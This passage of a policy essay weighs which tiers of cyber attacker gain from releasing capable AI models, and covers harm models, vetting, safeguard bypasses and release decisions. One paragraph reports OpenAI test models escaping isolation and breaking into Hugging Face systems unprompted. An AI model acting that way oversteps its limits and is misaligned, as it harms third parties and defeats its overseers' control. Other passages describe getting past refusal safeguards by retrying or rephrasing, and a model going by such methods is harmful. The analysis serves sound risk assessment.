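AI also makes it harder to tell which tier an attacker belongs to because, according to Anthropic, the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. Investigators who see only well-written code might mistake a novice for an expert, or credit AI with all of a lone expert's work. The hacktivist counts as low tier here because hacktivists usually do, but this one could have been a professional programmer. The Chinese students are an exception because Anthropic learned about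 their courses and one student's work experience. Similar background on more of the banned accounts would let researchers compare what people could do before they had AI with what they did afterwards.

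## How does the harm added by each tier change with the form of release?

Misuse records come from services that companies could monitor, so they can't show how much harm the same AI model would have done if released in another form. Anterola and colleagues estimated how much harm an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add in a year under several release conditions. Their figures for wider release are hypothetical because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations.

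In the paper's results, a public service adds $67.9 billion of harm a year, and the least skilled attackers add the most. Restricting the service to vetted users cuts the added harm to about $0.32 billion a year, and organised criminals then add the most.

### How the calculation works

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI. They divide this among ten types of attack, two for each of their attacker tiers, AT1 to AT5. For each type they apply the expected-harm formula to the attempts that AI adds:

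**added harm = extra attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

For example, they assume that attackers make 80 million phishing attempts a year to steal passwords. A public AI service adds 20%, or 16 million attempts, and 12% of those succeed. Each success does $10,000 of harm, so the added harm is $19.2 billion. For ransomware at large companies, AI adds only 5,000 attempts, but 60% succeed and each success does $4 million of harm, for a total of $12 billion. The 60% is the share of runs in which Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step test attack.

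| Tier | Types of attack | Harm without AI | Harm added by a public service | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 | Phishing, simple malware | $120 billion | $26.4 billion | 22% |
| AT2 | Business email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $140 billion | $23.3 billion | 17% |
| AT3 | Ransomware and data theft at large companies | $150 billion | $18 billion | 12% |
| AT4 and AT5 | Zero-day attacks, attacks through suppliers, attacks on infrastructure and whole countries | $90 billion | $0.25 billion | 0.3% |

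AT1 and AT2 both belong to the low tier, which therefore accounts for 73% of the added harm. At first sight, this strongly supports the argument that release mainly helps criminals with few resources.

Compared with the previous generation of AI rather than with no AI, Mythos Preview adds risk only through AT3, the middle tier. By the same method, a model that never completed the test attack would already add $49.9 billion a year, nearly all of it through AT1 and AT2. Moving from that model to Mythos Preview adds another $18 billion, all of it through AT3, because AT3's success rate is the only one Anterola and colleagues took from the test. A better model would presumably help phishers a little too.

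### Why vetting stops novices better than states

To compare release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply each tier's added harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a public service, 2 for open weights and close to 0 for internal use. For vetted access, it rises with the attacker's tier:

| Tier | Exposure factor for vetted access | Added harm per year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
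| AT1 | 0.001 | $26 million | 8% |
| AT2 | 0.005 | $116 million | 37% |
| AT3 | 0.009 | $162 million | 51% |
| AT4 | 0.045 | $11 million | 3% |
| AT5 | 0.09 | $1 million | Less than 1% |

AT1's share of the added harm falls from 39% with a public service to 8%, while AT3's rises from 27% to 51%. Every tier adds far less harm than it does with a public service, but AT1's harm falls by a factor of 1,000 and AT5's by a factor of only 11.

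The exposure factor depends mainly on the share of a tier's attackers who can get access. Anterola and colleagues assume that about 1% of AT1 attackers (novices) would get through vetting, compared with nearly all AT5 attackers (state groups). Other safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on use, then cut the remaining harm to roughly a tenth for both tiers.

A state can set up a front company with a plausible business or recruit someone who works for an approved user, while a novice with $1,000 can do neither. Organised criminals are in between, since they have money and can buy stolen accounts.

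Stolen accounts could also help the low tier more than these factors imply. The lone hacktivist whom Anthropic caught in 2026 ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen access. If vetting reduced AT1's exposure to 0.6% of the public level instead of 0.1%, these novices would again add about as much harm as AT3. Anterola and colleagues call their factors priors (starting guesses) and cite no measurements for them, so while the shift towards organised criminals is plausible, its size is also a guess.

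The factors for other kinds of release are harder to justify. For a public service with stronger safety filters, they fall from 0.60 for novices (AT1) to 0.45 for states (AT5), which implies that filters hinder states slightly more. That could be right if advanced attacks need more requests that a filter would notice, but skilled users should also be better at disguising their requests.

For open weights, Anterola and colleagues double the harm in every tier, to a total of $135.8 billion, to reflect the lack of restrictions on use. Because they use the same factor for every tier, their calculation can't show which tier gains most when a developer publishes a model's weights instead of running a public service. The factor may be higher for states, which have more computing capacity, and lower for novices, who might need someone to package the model first.

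### Does the calculation show that states gain little?

The $0.25 billion for AT4 and AT5 reflects less skilled newcomers trying state-level attacks, not what states gain. Anterola and colleagues count only extra attempts, and they assume that in these two tiers the extra attempts come from newcomers. They put the newcomers' chance of success at 1% or less, compared with 10% to 20% for the attackers already in those tiers.

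The calculation leaves out any improvement in existing state hackers' attacks, so it cannot confirm that these hackers gain little. Even a fairly small gain would change the ranking. By the same figures, AT4 and AT5 attacks already do $90 billion of harm a year, so a rise of about 29% would equal AT1's entire gain. If AI raised existing attackers' success rates by just a fifth, for example from 10% to 12%, it would add $18 billion, as much as AT3. The Chinese and Russian operations that Anthropic described make a gain of that size believable, though neither case measures it.

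The same omission affects the lower tiers. A phisher who was already active can use AI as easily as a newcomer can. If existing attackers in AT1 to AT3 also reached the success rates that Anterola and colleagues assign to the extra attempts, the added harm would be largest for AT2, at about $66 billion, compared with about $50 billion for AT1 and $48 billion for AT3.

AT3's figure depends heavily on the 60% success rate. Anterola and colleagues also estimated success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and got 8.4%. At that rate, AT3 would add only about $2.5 billion. They acknowledge the sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. It may be partly because the stage-by-stage figures describe ransomware gangs without AI. The two sets of figures are still hard to reconcile, because elsewhere in the calculation AT3 attackers without AI succeed 50% of the time.

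A more capable model would increase the harm AT3 adds. If the model completed the test attack every time, AT3 would add $30 billion, more than AT1. OpenAI's newest models have since broken into a harder test network in every completed run, so a model that always succeeds is no longer a remote possibility, at least on tests without active defenders.

The calculation ignores defenders' use of AI. Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature against phishing and ordinary malware, although they cite no measurement. If defensive AI prevented half of the harm added by AT1 and AT2, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion. If it prevented more than about 64%, AT3 would add more harm than AT1 and AT2 combined.

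The ranking also calls for caution because Anterola and colleagues assume that AI increases the number of attempts by a fixed percentage. They point out that a single attacker with autonomous agents might launch far more attacks than before, so the number of attempts would depend on the AI rather than on how many people want to attack. Tiers that can run more agents would then rank higher.

### The $500 billion estimate of cybercrime damage

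The $500 billion starting point comes from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Global Cybercrime Damages*, a report for the research organisation GovAI. They reviewed 27 estimates and then built their own from three parts:

- about $200 billion a year that individuals lose directly, scaled up from an American survey
- about $200 billion that businesses lose or spend on recovery, scaled up from a British government survey
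- about $100 billion in additional spending on defence

They give a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

The range is so wide because the estimate depends on what share of their losses victims report. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, mostly from Americans. Assuming losses in other countries are proportional to the size of their economies, the world total is about $630 billion if victims report 10% of what they lose and about $70 billion if they report 90%. Lukosiute and colleagues preferred surveys because surveys also reach victims who never report a crime.

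Every dollar figure in the harm calculation is proportional to this estimate of total damage. A public service would add $13.6 billion of harm a year if the estimate were $100 billion, and $135.8 billion if it were $1 trillion. The tiers' shares would stay the same, so uncertainty about total damage does not affect the ranking.

The ranking depends partly on what the estimate counts. Lukosiute and colleagues include state espionage in their definition of cybercrime, but they count only the money stolen and the money spent on responding to attacks and defending against them. If a spy copies the design of a fighter aircraft, the estimate includes the cost of cleaning up the manufacturer's network but not the loss of the design or the harm to national security.

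Anterola and colleagues then had to divide the $500 billion among attackers themselves, because the original estimate has no breakdown by tier. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and harm per success so that the ten types of attack added up to the right total. They also spread the $100 billion of defence spending across the attacks, even though no attacker receives that money and phishing by novices is probably not why banks hire security teams. The large shares of AT1 and AT2 result from these choices.

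### The $1 billion benchmark

Anterola and colleagues compare their totals with $1 billion, a figure from SB 53, a 2025 Californian law. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if an AI model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It penalises developers only for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, so exceeding $1 billion would not in itself break the law.

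The harm added by a public service exceeds $1 billion a year even with the lowest estimate of global damage. This is the only strong claim Anterola and colleagues make about dollar amounts, and it holds under all the changes to the tiers considered above. To get below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the level for a public service. Anterola and colleagues' factors for vetted access combine to about 0.5%, so the harm from vetted access would also exceed $1 billion if vetting let through slightly more than three times as much as they assume.

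The benchmark is also much smaller than the uncertainty about the cost of cybercrime. An extra $1 billion would add 0.2% to a total of $500 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that existing data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly, so nobody could check afterwards whether a release had stayed below the benchmark.

A deeper problem with the comparison, which Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, is that SB 53 concerns single incidents, while their totals add up millions of small crimes over a year. In their figures, a successful phishing attack does $10,000 of harm and a successful attack on a large company does $4 million. Only AT5 attacks average more than $1 billion. The law's definition therefore mainly covers AT5 attacks, the tier for which they assume almost no gain. By their numbers, AI would add one successful AT5 attack roughly every 380 years. If the existing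 AT5 attackers succeeded 12% of the time instead of 10%, there would be between one and two more successful attacks every year.

Middle-tier attackers can also cause an incident that large, as North Korea did with WannaCry. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a GovAI study from July 2026, concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled actors develop exploits like EternalBlue, worms that damage data would plausibly add billions of dollars of harm a year. The harm calculation covers ten attack types but not worms, so it omits one of the main ways a middle-tier group could cause a catastrophe.

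### What a second set of estimates found

Murray and colleagues modelled nine attacks, which allow a comparison without dividing up a global total. The table shows which of their four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) accounted for each result for the AI of late 2025.

| RAND level | Attack | Expected harm | Changes behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Rose most | Many more attacks, with a better chance of success |
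| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Rose | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Rose | Better chance of success |
| OC3 | Flooding websites with traffic | Rose | Better chance of success |
| OC3 | Ransomware against small firms | Rose | More attackers, with a better chance of success |
| OC3 | Ransomware against large firms | Fell | Better chance of success, but other estimates fell |
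| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure | Rose | Better chance of success |
| OC4 | Sabotage of large infrastructure | Rose | Better chance of success |
| OC5 | Espionage | Fell | All four factors fell |

No single factor explains the seven increases, and the two falls are unreliable. The largest rises in the number of attacks came at OC1 and OC2, which fits the idea that release brings in new low-tier attackers. But the chance of success also rose for both kinds of OC4 sabotage, so these results do not support setting the gain for capable states close to zero.

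Murray and colleagues used the two kinds of ransomware to test whether AI helps criminals move on to bigger victims, and found little sign that it does. The number of attackers targeting small firms increased, while the number targeting large ones barely changed. For infrastructure, the proportion of attackers targeting large rather than small facilities rose as AI improved, but successful attacks still grew faster against small ones.

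Human experts assessed only one attack, ransomware against small firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people for this assessment, and nine took part. The nine disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about the chance that each step would succeed, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as they considered more capable AI. A few very high estimates pulled the average total risk above the range that contained the middle half of the estimates.

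Some of the experts also seem to have been overconfident. Someone whose estimate is far from everyone else's should usually give a wider range of plausible values. Murray and colleagues scored how well each expert followed this pattern, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering it.

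For the same attack, the language models' probability estimates differed from the experts' by less than 6% on average, but their quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower. One of those quantities is the number of new attackers, which matters a great deal for the low tier. The other eight scenarios may therefore understate how many people AI would draw into crime.

The experts' reasons for disagreeing are at least as useful as their numbers. Some thought AI would bring in few new ransomware attackers because the main obstacle is getting accepted by an established gang. LockBit, for example, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to work alone with old leaked code, as many users of the Babuk and LockBit builders did. The experts also disagreed about whether a gang that could attack more often would want to, since more attacks attract more police attention.

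Experts also disagreed about differences within a tier. Some expected AI to help the weaker OC3 groups most, while others thought any established group already had the necessary skills. Even if the weaker groups improve most, total harm may not rise much, because a few criminals carry out most of the activity. One argument in the discussion was that the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80% of what is on offer.

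None of these estimates accounts for the form of release. Murray and colleagues assume that every attacker can use all of an AI model's dangerous capabilities, through open weights or by bypassing a service's safeguards. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, much like the exposure factors of Anterola and colleagues. If those factors are even roughly right, vetting would remove nearly all of the large increase in OC1 phishing but a smaller share of any gain in OC4 sabotage.

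## How should a release decision weigh the gains of each tier?

A company with a finished AI model has to decide who gets access, and with what safeguards, using the evidence it has now about who would gain from it. At least one company was sorting attackers into tiers for this purpose in 2019.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions. It was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It published the larger versions in May, August and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what OpenAI concluded about three tiers of attacker:

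- Low-skilled people with few resources discussed misusing GPT-2 on public forums, but showed little technical understanding. Such discussions had declined by May.
- People with moderate programming skills could build malicious products, such as spam tools. OpenAI saw little immediate risk from them.
- State-sponsored groups and others with similar skills were the most likely to have both the means and the motive. OpenAI could not observe them and left most of that work to governments and specialist companies.

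OpenAI found almost no misuse of GPT-2 before releasing the full version, but it monitored public forums, where intelligence services don't discuss their plans. It therefore had the least evidence about the tier it thought most likely to misuse the model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge this gap and mention that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

A better reason for the release was that withholding the model no longer achieved much. Students had already replicated GPT-2, and one group had published its version. This is an early form of the marginal-risk argument, and it is fairly convincing for a model that could do little more than write text. OpenAI also understood how much ease of use matters to the low tier, since it expected that someone might eventually build a simple interface that let unskilled people misuse such models.

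### Which attackers do today's thresholds cover?

The leading companies' biological thresholds specify a type of attacker, but their cyber thresholds do not.

| Company and date of framework | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | No attacker specified |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Low to medium resourced actors | No attacker specified |
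| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds and, separately, well-resourced teams | No threshold |

The OpenAI wording comes from the company's "High" thresholds, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, but the company still used the existing cyber criteria in September. Anterola and colleagues found that Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026, having never set a threshold for it.

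Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the clearest division by tier. One threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, whom a model might help to make a known type of weapon. The other concerns a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace a world-leading specialist, one of only a few hundred, whom the team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. A middle-tier group gains most from a release when it is in roughly this position, with money and organisation but without one scarce skill. Anthropic says the March 2025 version of the policy had a threshold for helping "moderately resourced state programs".

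The cyber thresholds are defined by what a model can do or how much harm could follow. OpenAI's High threshold covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. Google DeepMind's covers models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

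Perhaps companies specify attackers for biological risks because so few people have the skills to make a biological weapon, whereas attackers in every tier already hack. But not specifying them for cyber risks makes it harder to choose safeguards. A model that lets novices run routine attacks and one that helps only experts with unusually hard attacks could both count as severe cyber risks, yet identity checks would reduce the risk from the first much more.

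Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) considers tiers of actors when recommending how well to protect a model's weights. For biological weapons, Google thinks the people who would gain most are unlikely to match the ability of RAND's OC3 groups to steal weights. It therefore recommends RAND's second security level, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals. For cyber attacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the weights, but thinks stronger protection would not be worth the lost innovation because defenders could adapt after a theft.

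Stolen weights can spread beyond the thief, which this reasoning does not account for. The NSA's exploits reached North Korea and criminal gangs because someone who had obtained them published them. A company should therefore choose protection against the most capable likely thief, and count the harm from everyone who might get the weights afterwards. For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends protection roughly at RAND's fourth security level, though it says its own commitment to this depends on what competitors do.

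### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations because it was so good at finding software flaws. Anthropic wanted to let defenders fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The restriction makes sense only if most attackers, including many states, did not already have one.

Some evidence supports that assumption. The Associated Press article *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* describes tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. The United States has some of the world's best hackers and strong reasons to find the flaws in its own secure systems, but the model found some anyway. The account comes from one anonymous official and doesn't cover how many flaws American agencies know of in other countries' systems. Still, it is some evidence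 against the claim that top-tier states already have whatever a company's model can provide.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Within days, the US government ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models, according to The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of 'dangerous' Anthropic ban* (2026). Anthropic suspended access for everyone while it assessed the order.

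Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model. Lawfare reports that Anthropic said the method amounted to asking the model to fix flaws in a particular piece of software, which other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also do. More than 40 security experts made a similar point in an open letter and added that the order had taken the best models away from defenders, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

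If Anthropic's description was accurate, the weakness in its safeguards added little risk. But its reply concerned only one method of getting around them, so it was not proof that the model as a whole added little risk. The government's order was also badly matched to the tiers, because nationality is a poor guide to skill or intent, and a foreign intelligence service can obtain an American account more easily than an ordinary foreign programmer can.

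### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI began offering vetted users more help with hacking tasks in February 2026. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access that the company introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red provides models trained for security research. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors what they do and requires them to attest that their work is authorised. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key to log in.

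OpenAI tested how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On this test, Blue gives an attacker hardly anything beyond ordinary access, while Red completes about 63 times as many requests. OpenAI can therefore vet Blue users less strictly and focus its vetting on Red users. A stolen Red account would be valuable to a middle-tier gang, so stricter vetting also makes these accounts a more attractive target for skilled thieves.

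In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public, its first model to reach the "Critical" cyber threshold, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that a small group of testers would get its advanced cyber abilities first, followed by Daybreak Blue users. The model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

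In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker could offset much of that improvement by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards that might catch them. But refusals work much better when the company also notices repeated attempts and closes the account.

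### The cryptography findings

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods.

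The common argument about states could be wrong for a finding like this. An attacker usually needs intercepted data to benefit from breaking encryption, and intelligence services collect far more of it than criminals do. If the weaknesses affect digital signatures instead, criminals might be able to forge payments. Outsiders can't judge which tier would gain most without knowing the algorithm.

The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs" and moved up their own switch to new encryption standards to the first half of 2027. They did not claim that other states lacked the findings. The weaknesses have always existed, so a foreign agency could have found them years ago. Withholding the methods helps if none did, but replacing the encryption helps either way.

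Telling the US government was a release to a top-tier state. The NSA both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, and it had kept the EternalBlue flaw to itself. This time it publicly urged a faster move to new encryption. The government couldn't organise that move without knowing, so telling it was probably right, but the decision should still take the American gain into account.

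According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, while three federal bodies, including the NSA, said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments could be true if a few well-resourced attackers could use the weaknesses but most criminals could not.

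### Matching safeguards to tiers

The table gives a rough judgement of how each safeguard affects each tier, based on the cases and estimates so far.

| Safeguard | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Stop most people | Stop some, but gangs can buy or steal accounts | Stop few, because states can use front companies |
| Refusals | Stop people who give up or can't rephrase | Slow people down | Slow people down |
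| Account monitoring | Catches careless users | Catches large operations | May catch long campaigns, unless the state uses its own model |
| Protecting the weights | Prevents leaks that would reach novices | Stops most direct theft | Needs the strongest security |
| Early access for defenders | Helps if fixes reach small firms | Helps large firms most | Helps protect well-maintained networks |
| Patching | Removes easy targets slowly | Removes easy targets slowly | Quickly reduces access to well-maintained targets |

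A company worried mainly about novices can do a lot with identity checks and refusals. A company worried mainly about states has to rely more on protecting the weights and getting flaws fixed, because both still help when a state gets past the checks or has a model of its own.

The terms of early access limit how much it helps. The American congressman Josh Gottheimer objected that Anthropic's contracts prevented organisations from sharing what they learned about flaws with others at risk. Under such terms, a bank that could fix its own systems but not warn its suppliers would have protected far fewer people. *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, published by his office, reports that Anthropic then changed its approach.

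A company that keeps a model internal still needs safeguards, because the model can cause harm without being released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models, running with reduced safeguards during tests, escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it.

### How long does a restriction work?

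A restriction loses much of its value once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. The open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step test attack about four months after Mythos Preview first did, though less reliably. This gave attackers who could never have passed Anthropic's vetting a weaker substitute.

AISI's estimate that open-weight models are four to seven months behind leads to a similar conclusion. If a company tests a model for two months before giving defenders access, the defenders may have only two to five months before a comparable open model appears. OpenAI calls this brief advantage the "defender's window".

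A thief can use a stolen account or access key to get past a restriction before it is lifted. Physical security keys make a stolen password less useful, but they can't stop an approved user who turns out to be malicious. The company can close a stolen account once it notices the theft, but it can't recall open weights.

Distillation spreads capability more widely. Someone sends many requests to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. This takes money and staff, so the upper tiers can do it more easily, but novices also benefit if someone publishes the resulting model. Protecting the weights does not prevent distillation, because the copier needs only the answers. Refusals limit which abilities someone can copy, and monitoring can catch unusually large numbers of similar requests. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists a coordinated distillation campaign that the company disrupted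 in September 2026.

Falling prices matter most to attackers with small budgets. If an attack that costs $10,000 to run this year costs $1,000 next year, RAND's lowest level of attacker will be able to afford it. A state can already afford it at $10,000, but at the lower price it could run ten times as many attacks for the same money.

People disagree about whether governments should also restrict open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies have warned American policymakers about the risks of powerful open models, and that companies with closed models would benefit from tighter scrutiny of their rivals. Researchers and start-ups reply that broad access is essential for competition and scientific progress. The companies' commercial interest is a good reason to seek independent evidence, but it doesn't make their warning wrong. AISI's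 tests provide some of that evidence, since Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the test network.

### Should many small harms count as much as one large one?

Suppose one release would lead to 200,000 extra frauds a year costing $5,000 each, and another would create a 1% chance each year of an attack costing $100 billion. Each release would add $1 billion a year in expected harm. The frauds would mostly come from the lower tiers, while the attack would probably need a state or a well-organised group.

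A large attack may deserve more weight because a society may not recover fully from it, and a company can't learn from the first one and then adjust its safeguards. But the frauds are almost certain to happen, and their victims may never get their money back. Company frameworks mostly cover large attacks. Anthropic's policy covers harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves ordinary misuse to the company's other policies. Google DeepMind has added a lower threshold for biological, chemical and similar attacks that would do "significant but not severe harm".

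Adding everything into one total hides this disagreement. It seems better to estimate ordinary harm in dollars and set a separate limit on the chance of a catastrophe, so that a company can't use savings from less fraud to justify a greater chance of catastrophe.

### Does deterrence make states less dangerous?

One argument for worrying less about states is that they have more to lose. A government that destroys another country's infrastructure risks sanctions or retaliation, while a criminal in a country that won't extradite may risk very little. A state might therefore gain a capability but not use it.

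But North Korea and Russia caused most of the estimated damage from EternalBlue, so deterrence failed in those cases. Publicly available tools also weaken deterrence by making attacks harder to attribute. And criminals do face consequences. Police took over the systems of LockBit's operators, for example. Deterrence is a reasonable argument for lowering the estimate of destructive attacks by states, especially attacks that would be easy to trace, but a weak one for lowering the estimate of espionage, which states have carried out for years despite sanctions and indictments.

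### Can anyone verify that states already have a capability?

An intelligence agency won't publish what it can do. A company can ask its own government in confidence, but that government may not know what rival states have, and may prefer not to disclose its own capabilities. Past cases give no general rule. Buckeye had some of the NSA's tools before they leaked, but Symantec found no evidence that Buckeye used EternalBlue.

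A company can still treat the claim as a probability. If it thinks there is a 70% chance that a particular state already has a capability, it should count at least 30% of what that state would gain if it lacked the capability. The share is higher if the model would save the state labour even when it already has the capability. The company should make a separate estimate for each important state, because North Korea's gain is not reduced if China already has the capability.

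### Does marginal risk excuse each release in turn?

Google DeepMind's framework uses two baselines. A model reaches the biological or cyber threshold if it adds enough expected harm compared with a world without generative AI. But when the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. It could therefore release a model that crosses the threshold because a rival's public model is just as capable and less well protected.

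Under a policy OpenAI has had since 2025, the company might change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

The argument for such policies is that one company's restraint achieves little if attackers can use another model, and it takes a useful tool away from defenders. This is often true of a single release. But suppose each new model adds 5% to the harm possible with the models already available. After ten releases the total has risen by 63%, although no release added more than 5%. Two companies could produce this result by taking turns, each citing the other's last model to justify its own.

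A fixed baseline shows the total gain. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline for biology, and Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that a fixed baseline is difficult to use for hacking because the flaws and defences keep changing, so an ability that is advanced today may soon be common. A company could address this by publishing two comparisons, one with a fixed date and one with the models now available.

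A company can also keep some protections whatever its rivals do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic has committed to keep certain safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, even if competitors have none. A limit on one company's total risk would help too, but only a shared limit could stop several companies from raising their combined risk.

### How should defenders' gains count?

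Defenders lose useful capabilities when a company restricts a model. OpenAI conceded that limiting Astra would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such models can help defenders a great deal. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find more than 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control of a machine, all in the core of one widely used operating system.

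After someone finds a flaw, the maker still has to fix it and users have to install the fix. Suppose attackers would have found 10% of those 400 flaws, the maker fixes 90% of them, and half of users install the fixes in time. The benefit is then equal to protecting everyone from 18 flaws that attackers would have used. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which harms people who don't install it.

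The defensive benefits of a release don't protect equally against every tier of attacker. Widely installed fixes protect against all tiers, but a defensive tool that only large companies can use may push criminals towards smaller victims. The overall benefit depends on whether what helps expert defenders also reaches people without experts, as in the dispute over publishing offensive tools.

### A decision procedure

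A company could put these considerations together in seven steps:

1. List the harmful tasks that the model makes easier and the realistic ways to release it.
2. Estimate what each tier can do without the model, both now and at a fixed earlier date.
3. Estimate the harm each tier would add, including harm from existing attackers who could work faster or attack more targets.
4. For each form of release, estimate how much of that harm would get past the safeguards.
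5. Estimate the harm that defenders would prevent, counting only fixes that people install.
6. Compare the chance of a catastrophe with a limit that covers all of the company's releases that year.
7. Change the most doubtful assumptions, choose the option that holds up best, and decide in advance what would reopen the decision.

Suppose a company has a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in office routers. The company expects an open-weight model to match it in six months, so it counts only the harm done before then. The figures below are invented.

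The company expects an open-weights release to add $100 million of harm from the low tier, $300 million from the middle tier and $200 million from the top tier. The top-tier figure would be $400 million if no state already had the capability, but the company thinks there is an even chance that the relevant states already have it and would gain nothing. It estimates that 20% of the low tier's harm, 40% of the middle tier's and 60% of the top tier's would still occur with a public service that has safeguards. With vetted access, it estimates 1%, 5% and 25%.

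The company also considers giving vetted defenders access for three months before opening the service to the public. It assumes that fixes made in that time would prevent half of the harm that attackers would otherwise add in the next three months.

| Form of release | Low tier | Middle tier | Top tier | Harm prevented by defenders | Net added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million | $250 million | $350 million |
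| Public service | $20 million | $120 million | $120 million | $220 million | $40 million |
| Vetted access | $1 million | $15 million | $50 million | $150 million | −$84 million |
| Vetted, then public | $5.5 million | $37.5 million | $55 million | $185 million | −$87 million |

A negative number means that the release prevents more harm than it adds. The company then changes its assumption about states, which is the hardest to check:

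| Form of release | Net harm if states already have the ability | Net harm if no state has it |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $150 million | $550 million |
| Public service | −$80 million | $160 million |
| Vetted access | −$134 million | −$34 million |
| Vetted, then public | −$142 million | −$32 million |

An immediate public service does more good than harm if states already have the ability, but much more harm than good if they don't. The two options that start with vetted access are beneficial either way, so the company can choose between them and the others without determining whether states have the ability.

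The company also sets a 0.5% limit on the chance that its releases in one year will contribute to an attack costing more than $1 billion. Earlier releases have used 0.35%, which leaves 0.15%. The company estimates that open weights would add 2%, an immediate public service 0.3%, vetted access followed by a public service 0.1%, and vetted access alone 0.05%, so only the last two stay within the limit. Most of this risk comes from middle-tier groups that might build a worm, so it would not fall much even if every top-tier state already had the ability.

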